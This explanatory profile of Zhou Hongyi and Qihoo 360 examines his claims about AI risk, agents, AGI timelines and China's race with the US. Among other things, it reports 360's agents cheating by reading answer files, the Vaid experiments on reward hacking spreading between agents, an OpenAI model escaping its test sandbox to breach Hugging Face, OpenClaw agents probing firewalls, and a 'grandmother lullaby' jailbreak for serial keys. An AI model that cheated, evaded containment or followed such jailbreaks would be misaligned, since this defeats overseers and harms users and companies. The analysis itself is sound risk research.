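# Zhou Hongyi on the security risks of large AI models and on AGI in China

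## Who is Zhou Hongyi, and what is his stake in AI?

Zhou Hongyi (周鸿祎), born in Hubei province in 1970, is a Chinese entrepreneur who co-founded the internet security company 360 (Qihoo 360) and still runs it as chairman and general manager. The company grew by offering free antivirus software, later added a browser and a search engine, and has built AI products since 2023. In speeches, interviews and videos, Zhou argues that AI systems will at some point escape the control of the people who run them, but that China should still develop AI faster. He also sits on the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body whose members submit proposals but do not make law.

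### From keywords to antivirus

Zhou, who has a master's degree from Xi'an Jiaotong University, started his first well-known company, 3721, in 1998. It sold Chinese keywords that users could type instead of web addresses in Roman letters. Yahoo bought 3721 for US$120 million in 2004 and put Zhou in charge of its China business, but he and Yahoo's management did not get on. In 2005 Yahoo passed its Chinese operations to Alibaba, and Zhou left and founded Qihoo 360 with Qi Xiangdong.

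360 first listed in New York. At the end of 2015 a group of investors agreed to buy it out for about US$9.3 billion, and it later relisted in Shanghai. The US Commerce Department put it on an export blacklist in 2020, and the Defense Department named it a Chinese military company in 2022. US officials cited national security. Zhou gave a different explanation at the 2024 Internet Security Conference (ISC), a yearly event that 360 co-founded. Sun (2024), in *Founder of 360 Group Advocates for Open Access to AI Models*, reported him as saying that 360 was sanctioned because it had exposed 54 state-level hacking groups, and that the move home had replaced foreign shareholders with domestic ones and aligned the company with the national interest. 360 now does its security business mostly as a national champion, with government bodies and large Chinese enterprises among its main customers.

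Zhou, the chairman of 360, controls a little over half of its votes. He held 5.35% of the shares directly in mid-2026, and a holding company with another 47.10% has given him its votes while it winds itself up (三六零, 2026; 三六零 is the listed company's Chinese name). His public statements are therefore hard to separate from what 360 sells.

### Advertising pays for the security

Zhou joked at the 2024 conference that 360 lives by using advertising revenue to subsidise its security business, and he thanked users for looking at the ads. The description is fair, since free security software gets 360 onto people's computers and introduces them to its browser and search engine, and the company then sells advertisers access to that traffic. The breakdown for 2025 comes from the summary of 三六零's annual report, *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), and the percentages of the total are calculated from its figures.

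| Line of business | Revenue in 2025 (billion yuan) | Share of total | Change on 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet advertising and services | 4.394 | 51% | +5.5% |
| Value-added internet services, such as subscriptions and games | 1.950 | 22% | +41.4% |
| Security and other | 1.446 | 17% | +12.3% |
| Smart hardware, such as cameras and doorbells | 0.798 | 9% | −21.3% |

About a sixth of 360's revenue comes from security and "other" business combined, though most people think of the company as a security vendor. The summary does not split costs by business, so revenue alone cannot prove that other businesses subsidize security. But Sun reported Zhou as saying that 360 spent nearly 30 billion yuan on security research over a decade. Ten years of security sales at the 2025 level would bring in only about half of that, so the rest came from elsewhere, presumably advertising.

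三六零 also has no money to waste. It lost 492 million yuan in 2023 and 1.094 billion in 2024, then made 263 million in 2025, mostly from one-off items. Its latest quarterly filing, *2026年第三季度报告* (2026), shows a profit of 324 million yuan for the first nine months of 2026. Revenue rose 4% over that period but fell 4% in the third quarter. Because the company's old business is barely growing, Zhou has a strong reason to want AI to become its new one.

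360 has carried its earlier approach to free products into AI. In 2024 Zhou announced that 360 would give away its large model for cybersecurity. According to Sun's report, customers had to buy 360's standard products or already own them to get it, because the model runs only alongside 360's other security software.

### Brain and hands

Most of what Zhou says about AI depends on two terms, "large model" and "agent". A large language model, which he calls a "large model" (大模型), is a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce language. If a user asks it for a train to Shanghai, it writes an answer, which may or may not be correct. An agent is a large model with tools and permissions, so it can look up the timetable, fill in the form and pay for the ticket.

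The agent is mostly a loop. The model writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to open a file or send a message. An ordinary program carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the model signals that the job is done.

In 钛媒体's *周鸿祎谈AI：尽头不是能源，是安全*, a long interview from October 2026, Zhou compares the large model to a brain and the agent to hands and feet. A model on its own can at worst produce nonsense, such as an article full of invented facts, which he finds tolerable. An agent can press buttons and run a production line, so its mistakes do more damage. The comparison is a good first lesson for a factory manager because it directs attention to what the software has permission to act on.

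The brain-and-hands comparison is misleading in a few ways, though. Hands belong to one body, whereas a single model can drive thousands of agents at once, and an operator can swap the model inside an agent for a different one. Unlike a person's hands, an agent's "hands" are passwords and access rights that somebody granted and can withdraw. The comparison makes the brain look harmless by itself, but a model with no tools can still talk a person into doing something harmful. Zhou also uses the image inconsistently. He says in one sentence that the agent *is* the hands and a few lines later that it *has* hands, which makes it the whole creature. The second version is closer to how engineers use the word "agent".

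### Building a model, then leaving the race

Zhou first showed a prototype of 360's chatbot in public on 29 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared. He stressed that he was satisfying the audience's curiosity, not launching a product. Yicai Global (2023) reported that the prototype often gave wrong answers, such as crediting Lionel Messi with 100 goals for Argentina when he had 102. Zhou estimated that Chinese models were two to three years behind OpenAI's GPT-4. The next day, 360's shares hit the exchange's 10% daily limit at one point, then closed 2.4% up.

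Eleven weeks later, Zhou was more optimistic about Chinese models. *China's Latest ChatGPT Rival Is 360 Zhinao 4.0* (Lv, 2023) covers the launch of 360 Zhinao (360智脑, roughly "360 intelligent brain"), which handled text, pictures, speech and video and went straight into 360's browser, search engine and security software. Zhou now said that Chinese models had already matched GPT-3.5 and were chasing GPT-4 "at a rate beyond imagination". Neither report mentions a test to support his March claim of a gap or his June claim of rapid progress. He may have learned something between the two, but he also had a product to launch.

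Less than three weeks after launching a general-purpose model, Zhou told a Beijing conference that the real opportunity was in selling models to companies. According to *Founder of Chinese internet security company 360 sees real opportunity* (Gao, 2023), he argued that public models have little specialist knowledge of any particular trade, give answers that are not reliable enough, and might leak the internal know-how that companies feed them. He also argued that a model with hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) costs too much to train and run. He proposed using several small models instead, each trained on an industry's or a firm's own data for one kind of task and run on the customer's premises. Security and control were part of the pitch from the start, because a company that keeps its model in-house also keeps its data there.

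This enterprise doctrine has held up better than the claims about catching GPT-4, and 360 acted on it. By April 2025 the company had trained and delivered models in nearly 20 specialised fields, according to 三六零's *2024年度“提质增效重回报”行动方案的年度评估报告* (2025), a progress report to shareholders. That count doesn't show how well the models worked or what customers paid for them.

Meanwhile, 360 relied increasingly on other companies' models. In July 2024 it launched an assistant that let users choose among models from 15 Chinese providers, including Baidu, Tencent and Huawei Cloud, within 360's own products. Critics call this "wrapping", meaning a company putting its label on someone else's technology. According to Sun's report, Zhou replied that wrapping can be shallow or deep, and that building models into an office suite is the deep kind. He has a point about where users find value, but he is still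 arguing for being a good distributor, which is what 360 had been in the browser business.

Zhou told 任 and 杨 (2024), in *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路*, that China's crowded field of model makers, which the Chinese press had nicknamed the "hundred-model war", would split between ever larger models and specialised models of perhaps ten billion parameters. He said the specialised models suited China because it was short of chips and data. The field did split, and 360 pursued specialised models as he recommended, but Chinese developers did not give up on the larger ones. By October 2026 Zhou himself was saying that China's general models had reached at least the threshold of the world's top tier.

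360's most recent shift was from models to agents. Deep News' *360 Group's Zhou Hongyi* (2025) reports that he announced "All In Agent" as the company's strategy at its twentieth anniversary in August 2025. In a speech the following January, he said large models were mostly chatbots that struggled with complicated business problems, and that only agents could put them to real use, as reported in 环球网's *周鸿祎剧透360将发布“短剧智能体” 用户输入剧本即可生成漫剧大片* (2026). In July 2026, 360 released Nami Work (纳米Work), an agent platform for companies. 雷峰网's *发挥20年安全原生优势，360发布新一代企业智能体工作平台纳米Work* promotes it, starting in the headline, on the strength of 360's twenty years in security. In the October interview with 钛媒体, Zhou said 360 would not compete in base models, the big general-purpose models that everything else runs on. It had chosen agent platforms and AI security, where it did not need to be the leading company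 as long as it survived the AI wave.

One can read this as a retreat from a race 360 was losing, or as a plan Zhou had announced by July 2023. The company's funding decisions suggest that its main focus had never moved far from security. When 360 raised 4.8 billion yuan from investors in 2020, it earmarked 1.158 billion for an AI research centre and 515 million for a cybersecurity one. In spring 2022, half a year before ChatGPT, it cut the AI centre to 178 million and raised the security centre to 2.34 billion, according to the 2026 filing by 三六零. Some cuts were unavoidable, because the original plans added up to nearly twice what 360 had raised. The figures also cover only this one fundraising, so they don't show what 360 spent on AI from other funds once ChatGPT arrived.

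### What fear of AI does for 360

360 sells tools to monitor, restrain and switch off AI agents. Customers have more reason to buy these tools along with an agent if they believe it may get out of control inside the company network than if they think of it as ordinary office software.

三六零's annual report summary links the growth of the security market to the threats behind it. It cites the research firm IDC, which found that 61% of the Chinese customers it surveyed plan to buy security products built on large models within one to three years, and which forecasts that sales of security agents will grow by more than 230% a year to reach US$1.6 billion in 2028. The threats the summary lists include 281 security flaws found in a 2025 public test of Chinese AI models. That figure comes from a white paper by 360's own security subsidiary, so the group sells protection against dangers that it also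 measures. 中财网's *三六零费用管控见效 AI安全登顶全球榜单* (2026) reports a broker's view that 360's scarce position in AI and security justifies a higher share valuation.

But fear of AI helps 360 only if companies still want to install agents. If they concluded that agents were too dangerous, 360 would lose sales of both its agent and the product that guards it. 360 benefits most when the public believes that AI is both dangerous and indispensable, which is very close to what Zhou tells them. He attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 as a representative of security companies. According to 界面's *周鸿祎：AI竞争进入拼落地、拼安全阶段* (2026), his message there was that AI competition had entered a stage of deployment and security, both of which 360 offers.

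None of this makes him wrong. He had worked in security for most of two decades before ChatGPT, and someone who sincerely held his views might well build the same company. He also says openly that AI threatens 360's own business. 钛媒体's *周鸿祎一小时密集输出：AI落地最大的误区，是把先进发动机装在马车上* quotes him in June 2026 predicting that model makers will mercilessly finish off traditional security vendors. That would be an odd prediction from someone who only wanted to sell antivirus software, though less odd from someone urging customers towards the newer product.

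In the October interview, Zhou said that American labs talk up the dangers of their models partly for publicity and partly so that regulation will hold back rivals trying to catch up, but he added that the dangers are real. It seems reasonable to treat his own warnings the same way, discounting the emphasis and checking the substance separately.

### The chairman as influencer

Zhou's public presence matters almost as much as his products. He posts on Weibo, China's main microblogging site, makes short videos, hosts livestreams and gives keynotes, especially at ISC. Some of the headlines in DoNews' *周鸿祎*, a running index of the outlet's coverage of him, read like celebrity news. In April 2024 he auctioned his used Maybach limousine for 9.9 million yuan, with bids starting at 600 yuan. The following January he offered a hundred electric cars to users of 360's AI search app. He has told the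 entrepreneur and livestreamer Luo Yonghao that an online following helps prepare the way for products, but can also turn against the person who built it, because anyone who talks a lot will eventually say something wrong. By the time of that conversation, a former car-industry marketing chief had called him unfit to review cars.

Short claims with large numbers do well in these formats, and Zhou supplies them. In January 2026 he predicted that the world would enter the era of ten billion agents that year. Three months later he predicted ten billion for China alone in three to five years, according to 环球网's *周鸿祎谈AI风险:龙虾类智能体仍存安全隐患,“安全智能体”成关键解法* (2026). In the January speech he also predicted that computing demand would grow perhaps a billionfold in ten years, and he used the speech to tease a 360 product that turns scripts into animated dramas.

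Zhou is more careful when he speaks at length. 钛媒体 interviewed him for almost two hours and headlined the piece with his statement that loss of control is certain and unavoidable, which is all that most of his audience will have read. Further down, Zhou himself asks whether loss of control would have really serious results, and answers that today it probably would not.

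## What does he say can go wrong, and why does he call loss of control certain?

Zhou's account of what AI might do wrong has changed a lot since 2023, mostly for the better. He began with self-awareness, predicting in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, that it would probably become self-aware within two to three years and threaten the human race. He reasoned that a system with hundreds of billions of parameters would develop abilities its designers could not predict (Shi, 2023, *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years*, citing the Chinese news site The Paper). He said earlier AI had only matched keywords to stored answers, while ChatGPT answered flexibly, more like a person.

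The three years in Zhou's forecast ended in February 2026. By then no AI had threatened humanity, which was the part of the forecast that mattered. Nobody had shown that ChatGPT or any other model was self-aware either, though that part could be called undecided because there is no agreed test for self-awareness. Zhou was right that large models would surprise their makers but wrong about what the surprise would be, and he later dropped self-awareness from his argument.

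In between, he was much calmer. The Hong Kong broker uSMART summarised an interview, apparently from 2024, in which he put the chance of AI controlling or enslaving people at "very small" for now and called the prospect relatively remote. He thought films like *The Terminator* had made people worry too much. In a little under four years, he went from calling the threat probable to calling it remote, and then, in October 2026, to calling loss of control "certain". By 2026, however, he meant something much broader than enslavement by machines, so the three estimates are not of the same thing.

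### Short, medium and long term

Zhou gave his clearest list of dangers at an October 2023 computer security conference that Sina reported on. The short-term risks, which he called the most urgent, come from the large model itself: attacks on the systems that run it, data leaks and harmful output. The medium-term risk is people using models for harm, such as scams with swapped faces and cloned voices. The long-term risk is a more powerful AI that endangers human survival.

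He had given an example of the short-term kind at ISC that August. If a user asks ChatGPT for pirated Windows serial numbers, it refuses. But if the user describes a grandmother who used to read out serial numbers as a lullaby and asks it to recreate the scene, it writes out ten working ones, according to Zhou. A firewall doesn't help because the user gets the serial numbers through conversation, without breaking into anything. Zhou added in October that a specialised model inherits the safety problems of the general model it is built on.

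The labels are a bit misleading as a timetable, since Zhou described face-swapping fraud as increasingly rampant when he filed it under "medium-term". The three groups make more sense as causes of harm: the model's own defects, human criminals, and a future, stronger AI. Zhou now worries most about a case that fits none of them very well, in which an AI of today's strength does damage while trying to do its job.

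### Hallucination as a talent

Zhou has always seen hallucination, a model's confident statement of something false or invented, as more than a defect. At the August 2023 conference, according to 环球网, he said that ChatGPT comes closest to human intelligence when it has no answer and makes one up with a straight face. He thought this was harmless in entertainment and possibly useful to someone writing a novel or a script, but that it could be disastrous in medicine, for instance if the model reported cancer on a scan that showed none.

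China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025) reports that he took the same view as a CPPCC member, asking for flexible regulation that would tolerate a moderate degree of hallucination, because developers should not have to restrict a model's creativity just for accuracy.

Zhou has a point that creativity and fabrication share an origin. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a plausible next piece of text, and the same process can produce a good plot twist or a court case that never happened. But making a model more accurate needn't make it less creative. A developer can train it to answer "I don't know" when it lacks a fact and still let it write fiction, and a hospital can require it to work from the patient's file. Zhou's useful point is that how much fabrication people tolerate should depend on the job.

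Tolerance should also depend on what the model has access to. Less than three months after asking for tolerance, Zhou told a forum in Tianjin that an agent that hallucinates, or that an attacker manipulates, might send an important email by mistake or halt a production line, according to 环球网. One of the attacks he named is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

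### Fraud and other crime

Of Zhou's warnings, those about criminals have proved the most accurate. In the February 2023 interview he said that hackers were using ChatGPT to write phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. In March 2024 he warned that better AI would allow more targeted and realistic deepfakes (faked video or audio of real people) for use in fraud. That summer he added attack software and phishing websites to the list, according to Ma (2024) in *360 Group invest in cybersecurity large models*.

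Ma also describes a case that Hong Kong police disclosed in February 2024. Fraudsters had used deepfakes to impersonate a multinational company's chief financial officer in a video conference. An employee in Hong Kong believed the impersonation and transferred HK$200 million. The fraud came to light only when the employee checked the request with headquarters.

In that case, the criminals chose the victim and the software did what they wanted, so no AI escaped anyone's control. A phone call to headquarters before the transfer would also have stopped the crime, and it would have cost less than most of the security industry's products.

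### Why agents worry him more

By July 2026 Zhou was saying that the security risk of agents is ten times as serious as that of models. iFeng's *周鸿祎谈OpenAI智能体逃逸事故* (2026) reports the figure without any calculation, and it is unclear what he would be measuring. He could mean ten times as many accidents or accidents that do ten times the damage, so the figure is best read as emphasis.

The reason behind Zhou's warning about loss of control is sound enough, since an agent can act on its own mistakes, and agents now connect to the software of companies, government offices, factories and cities. Zhou said in April 2026 that the industry's focus had moved from AI that can talk to AI that can carry out tasks, and that companies using agents faced uncertain behaviour and new kinds of attack.

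Zhou's example of a bad agent is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that Chinese users nicknamed "the lobster". In the October 2026 interview with 钛媒体, he called it a toy that geeks had made for themselves. To satisfy the user, it will download any software, use any permission and write its own tool if none exists. Once inside a company network, he said, OpenClaw agents probed the firewall and tried to manipulate databases as a means to some other end. He thought this worse than a virus, because a virus is not intelligent. The interviewer had asked about an experiment that nearly brought 360 down, but Zhou gave no date and described no outage or damage. He told the story to explain why 360 had built its own agent platform differently, so it also promotes that platform.

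In the October 2023 speech, Zhou presented agents as part of the answer to the control problem. He announced that 360 would launch an agent framework that would make large models more capable and also constrain them. A framework can do both because the program that passes on a model's requests can also refuse some of them. Three years later, Zhou saw agents as most of the control problem.

An accident at OpenAI seems to have hardened his view. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers considered it the first real-world case of AI loss of control, and that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences.

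In China, some people took the incident as the moment AI "awakened", and others suspected that OpenAI had staged it for publicity. In September, 求是网, the website of the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, carried a programme that presented both views and invited Zhou to comment. He had already rejected the idea of an awakening in July. He called the incident a watershed for AI safety and a "goal-driven" loss of control, in which the agent had no malice but nobody could predict what it would do to complete its task. He considered that a more urgent danger than an awakening.

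OpenAI's later account supports this reading. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published a month later, discusses the causes in terms of misalignment and reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Zhou had reached much the same diagnosis within three days of OpenAI's disclosure. His view had changed considerably since February 2023, when he expected the threat to humanity to come from a self-aware machine.

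### Four facts about what AI can do

Zhou gives his fullest argument in the October interview. He begins with what he calls four facts. 钛媒体's introduction presents them as his grounds for saying that loss of control is certain, but Zhou himself concludes only that together they give AI great destructive power, and says he cannot call this harm yet. He then gives his reasons for expecting AI to misuse that power.

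The first fact is that large models have grown into agents.

The next risk Zhou describes is the automated discovery of software flaws. His example is Mythos, a family of models from the American AI company Anthropic. He says it finds flaws faster than people can, finds some that people cannot, and does it cheaply. He calls this a turning point because even the best hacker must first find a way in, and once that is found, an agent that can program can easily write the attack.

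Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that, contrary to Zhou's view, the leap was in exploiting flaws, the step he considers simple. The research group combined about fifteen tests of hacking skill, most of which measure how well a model exploits a flaw. On that scale, the first version, Mythos Preview, was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

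The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May 2026, just after Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited piece of code. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, rated it as good as elite human researchers but saw no new classes of flaw. Zhou is right that AI has become very good at finding flaws, but Epoch AI argues that it already was before Mythos.

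His third fact is that hacking skill can now be copied. 360 says it has caught about 60 state-backed hacking groups, and Zhou describes how developers can distil such attackers' experience into an agent. A human hacker who scores 100 out of 100 is rare and needs sleep, while an agent that scores 80 can run as a thousand copies at once. The scores are invented, but software is easy to copy, and this seems to be the most solid of his four facts. The copies share the same blind spots, which helps defenders somewhat, but attackers need only one copy to get through.

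The fourth is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a better one. Zhou compares it to a virus that evolves around each new drug, and expects AI to change faster than people can understand or manage it. He concedes that no mature method of self-improvement exists yet. He relies on what OpenAI and Anthropic say about their internal work, but in the same interview he accuses American labs of exaggerating for effect, so by his own standards this is the weakest of the four.

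### How a goal overrides good behaviour

Zhou then asks why AI must go wrong, and gives three ways it could happen. Bad people may use it. He says this is not the AI's fault, and that a company can guard against it by keeping them out. AI may also make random errors, because a model calculates with probabilities and sometimes produces something nobody expected. Or it may pursue its goal too hard, which he considers the most likely and most frightening of the three.

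His reasoning about goals goes roughly like this:

1. People build agents to get work done, so they have to give them goals.
2. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and gets a reward for succeeding.
3. A model trained this way acquires a drive to finish the task. Zhou calls this a kind of will.
4. Developers then add alignment, training meant to make the model act on human intentions and values. Zhou compares it to the political education classes in Chinese schools.
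5. When the goal is strong enough, the alignment stops working. Of ten steps the agent takes towards the goal, perhaps one conflicts with human interests, and the agent takes it anyway because it seems justified.

Nothing in this list requires consciousness, and Zhou says it is a mistake to think a machine without it cannot hurt people. He illustrates the danger with a story about an AI that has to make ballpoint pens, runs out of materials and decides that humans are competing for its resources. The story closely resembles the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips. Zhou also describes a scenario from disaster films in which the power and supplies fail, and within a week well-dressed ladies and gentlemen are looting the supermarket.

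Zhou also cites 360's own safety tests. He says that if an agent discovers the answers in another directory on the disk, it will always look them up first and cheat. He doesn't name the model, give the number of trials or cite a written report. He also doesn't say whether anyone had told the agent to leave the other directory alone. If nobody had, reading the file was a sensible shortcut, and the result reflects the test's setup more than the agent's willingness to cheat. The observation is believable, since other researchers have seen similar behavior, but "always" is too strong without numbers to support it.

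### Does every model cheat?

Zhou says that all of today's models tend to use any means to reach their goal. Reinforcement learning can produce this tendency. Training is based only on the score, so if a cheat earns the reward, the model becomes more likely to cheat. If the graders catch the cheat and withhold the reward, the same training makes cheating less likely. How much a model cheats therefore depends on what its developers rewarded, so the tendency is probably stronger in some models than in others.

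Some AI agents do cheat to reach a goal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade cheating, so an honest agent could hand in correct code and fail, or report the fault. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. The other 93% had the same goal and kept to the rule, so this result falls far short of agents using "any means".

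When agents could see one another's work, 94% of those who saw a record of a teammate's cheat being accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even one sentence could produce much of this effect. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated.

One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, which is a counterexample to "all models", at least for this task. The result may not hold for other Claude models, because Vaid tested only one and cites another study in which an earlier version copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The findings are also limited because every task was a programming problem with the same kind of trap, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

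These results fit Zhou's supermarket example better than they fit his explanation of it. He says that need strips away people's morals, but in Vaid's experiments the need stayed the same while whether the agents saw others getting away with it changed. Looting also tends to spread when people see others getting away with it.

### How certain is "certain"?

Suppose an agent does something its operators would have forbidden in one task out of a million, and the tasks are independent. The chance of at least one such failure in *n* tasks is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. That is about 10% for a company that runs 100,000 tasks and above 99.99% for one that runs ten million. With the billions of agents that Zhou expects, a failure will happen somewhere almost every day.

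In that sense he is right, because it had already happened by the end of July 2026. But a security company's customer is likely to hear that it is certain to happen to them, which is a much stronger claim than that it is certain to happen somewhere. Zhou's claim is weaker still because he leaves the size of the harm open. He compares a lost pet mouse with a tiger on the loose, and says that loss of control is certain in either case. His claim therefore covers both an agent that peeks at an answer file and one that breaks into another company, which makes it very hard to get wrong.

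Zhou's stronger claim is that loss of control is philosophically unavoidable, but this doesn't follow from his argument. He shows that a goal can override alignment. To prove that loss of control is unavoidable, he would have to show that no training or restriction on permissions could make the failure rate low enough, and he doesn't try. He probably wouldn't want to, since 360 sells such restrictions.

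The assumption that failures are independent may also be wrong, and the evidence on this partly supports Zhou. Vaid placed agents in networks of 256, with one planted cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Failures that spread like this come in clusters, so a company might see none for months and then a great many at once. But when the same networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

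## How near does he think AGI is, and why does he oppose slowing down?

Zhou expects AI to escape its operators' control but still wants China to build it faster. His reasons depend partly on how soon he expects AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level ability) and partly on how far behind the United States he thinks China is. Both estimates have changed a lot since 2023, and so has his definition of AGI.

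### Sora and the shorter wait

In February 2024 OpenAI showed Sora, a model that turned a written description into a video up to a minute long. Zhou wrote on Weibo that Sora cut the wait for AGI from ten years to one, according to the newspaper 海峡都市报. Coinlive's *OpenAI burst Sora detonates Web3 AI* dates the post to 16 February and gives the new wait as "one or two years". *科技速览* (2024), a press digest from Guangzhou, carries both versions, each from a different financial newspaper. Both periods had passed by the end of February 2026.

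Zhou reasoned that a model can't make realistic video without understanding how the physical world works. He said earlier video tools arranged shapes on a flat picture without any model of physics. In Sora's videos, a tank could wreck a car but a car never wrecked a tank, so he thought the model had learned something about force. He gave a more everyday example in Global Times' *Chinese firms can narrow AI gap with US* (2024). He said a drawing program can put a dog in the snow by copying pictures, but showing the dog playing while snow falls takes common sense.

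He thought ChatGPT had solved the first problem on the way to AGI, which was getting machines and people to understand each other. But a robot sent to fetch tomatoes and fry eggs also has to know that eggs break when dropped and tomatoes don't. An AI would learn far more of this from watching every film and every video on YouTube and TikTok than it could from text.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected that lifelike video doesn't show that a system understands the physical world. He argued that generating a plausible clip is very different from predicting what causes what. The Guangzhou digest lists clips that support him, such as one in which a grandmother blows on candles and the flames don't move. OpenAI itself pointed to a scene of wolf cubs in which some cubs appeared from nowhere or vanished.

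LeCun seems to have been closer to right. Zhou's tank example is weak evidence, because nearly all footage of tanks hitting cars ends the same way, so a model that only imitates footage would also get it right. In *Sora 2 发布* (2025), OpenAI called the first Sora the "GPT-1 moment" for video, after the earliest model in the line that led to ChatGPT, and recalled that older video models might teleport a missed basketball into the hoop. OpenAI does agree with Zhou that video models matter for teaching AI about the physical world, which supports the direction he predicted but not his timeline.

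### Which AGI?

In March 2026, a month after the longer Sora deadline, Zhou said that agents had reached the level of AGI. Although the timing is close to his 2024 forecast, that forecast was about machines that learn how the physical world behaves, and an agent can handle files and software on a computer without that knowledge.

By October he was complaining to 钛媒体 that American companies had announced the AGI era by lowering the bar. He said AGI used to mean an AI as brilliant as Einstein, but these companies now used the term for an AI with agents that could roughly outdo an ordinary person. He also accused them of quietly swapping concepts by treating recursive self-improvement as if it must lead to AGI.

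The complaint is reasonable, but it also applies to his own claim from March. It is hard to see how the agents of that spring could have met the Einstein standard for AGI, so he was probably using something close to the ordinary-person standard himself. His forecasts aren't worth comparing, because he hasn't used "AGI" consistently.

### His answer to the pause letter

In late March 2023 Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of others signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Zhou answered on 30 March that it was too early to worry, though five weeks earlier he had warned that ChatGPT might become self-aware and threaten humanity.

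Global Times' *AI development ‘should not stop’, as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023) and Liu (2023), in *360 Security Group founders says it's too early to worry about risks*, give his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. GPT is starting an industrial revolution that will matter more than the invention of the internet.
2. It will raise productivity sharply, which makes countries more competitive.
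3. Chinese companies need about two years to reach GPT-4's level, so China has to catch up.
4. The evolution of AI no longer depends on what any individual wants.
5. "The greatest risk to security" is therefore a lack of development.

In the same Weibo post, Zhou predicted that GPT-6 to GPT-8 would develop consciousness and might even evolve into a new species, according to Jiang in *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*. Zhou added that nobody had a definitive answer to the security problems this would bring.

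That is very hard to reconcile with "too early to worry". It makes sense to put off dealing with an expected danger only if there is some reason to think there will be time later, and neither the rapid progress he described nor the lack of an answer provides one. China's lag might excuse Chinese developers from worrying about their own models, but the GPT models in his forecast are American, and a new species that escaped in California would be a problem for China too.

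The six-month pause proposed in the letter would also have done China little harm. If no Chinese company was within two years of GPT-4, a pause above that level would have held back only the leaders. Zhou at least partly recognized this, since he wrote that a moratorium wouldn't hinder Chinese models. He could therefore have signed on competitive grounds alone.

### Is backwardness a security risk?

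Zhou's position is easier to defend if one knows that the Chinese word 安全 means both safety from accidents and security against enemies. The letter was mostly about safety, while Zhou's reply was mostly about security. A country without good models of its own has to rent them from foreign suppliers, who can cut it off. It also has to defend its networks against attackers with better AI, and it learns about the failures of the most advanced systems second-hand. If this is right, Zhou can consistently warn that AI is dangerous and that it is worse to face other people's AI without having your own.

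He does not oppose rules either. In February 2024 he told Global Times that reasonable regulation should help AI develop, because without any, good people might not be able to use the tools. In a July 2026 speech, he repeated that not developing is the greatest insecurity and also asked for AI that stays safe and controllable, according to 新浪网's *54岁360创始人周鸿祎：中国AI凭4-8倍成本差抢全球定价权，能否改写产业规则？* (2026). The article's last line discloses that an AI wrote it, so it may not give his exact words.

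The defence leaves out the effect on the other side. If China speeds up because America is ahead, and America speeds up because China is gaining, both have less time to test what they build. Zhou has described much of this himself. In the October 2026 interview he said that American excitement about self-improving AI was partly a response to China's progress, and that everyone was pressing the accelerator while shouting for the brakes. He also fears that AI will come to change faster than people can understand it, which a race makes more likely regardless of who wins.

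The crux is arguably whether the leading countries could slow down together and check on each other.

Zhou's fourth step assumes that countries can't stop together. If that is right, a country that stops alone gives up influence and removes little of the danger. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng was also sceptical, calling the pause unrealistic unless governments stepped in, which he opposed. But governments can step in, and Zhou sits on a body that advises the Chinese government, one of the two whose involvement would matter most.

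### How far behind is China?

Zhou has always insisted that there is a gap, and told Global Times that a country that thinks every day that it is far ahead will never catch up. His estimates, including two from 2023 already described, are listed below.

| Date | Zhou's estimate |
|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | Chinese models are two to three years behind GPT-4 |
| 30 March 2023 | Two years behind GPT-4 |
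| June 2023 | Level with GPT-3.5 and closing on GPT-4 very fast |
| February 2024 | The gap with the US can narrow within one or two years, once the technical direction is clear |
| October 2026 | At least at the threshold of the world's top tier, with computing power as the bottleneck |

The two-year estimate held up well. It implied a Chinese model at GPT-4's level by about March 2025, and in January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1. Kai-Fu Lee (2025), in *李开复《金融时报》专栏*, judged that R1 matched every leading closed American model of the time with a fraction of the computing power. Lee runs a Chinese model company, so he isn't neutral, but R1 was clearly well past GPT-4's original level.

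His 2024 forecast that the gap would narrow also did fairly well. He thought America's real advantage lay in choosing the direction, as with the transformer, the network design behind GPT. Chinese teams could then follow quickly, especially when rivals published their papers or code. He compared this to electric cars, where Tesla bet on batteries and the Chinese carmaker BYD later got the chance to outsell it. A June 2026 column in DoNews cites research that put DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it calls China's strongest model, about eight months behind the American frontier.

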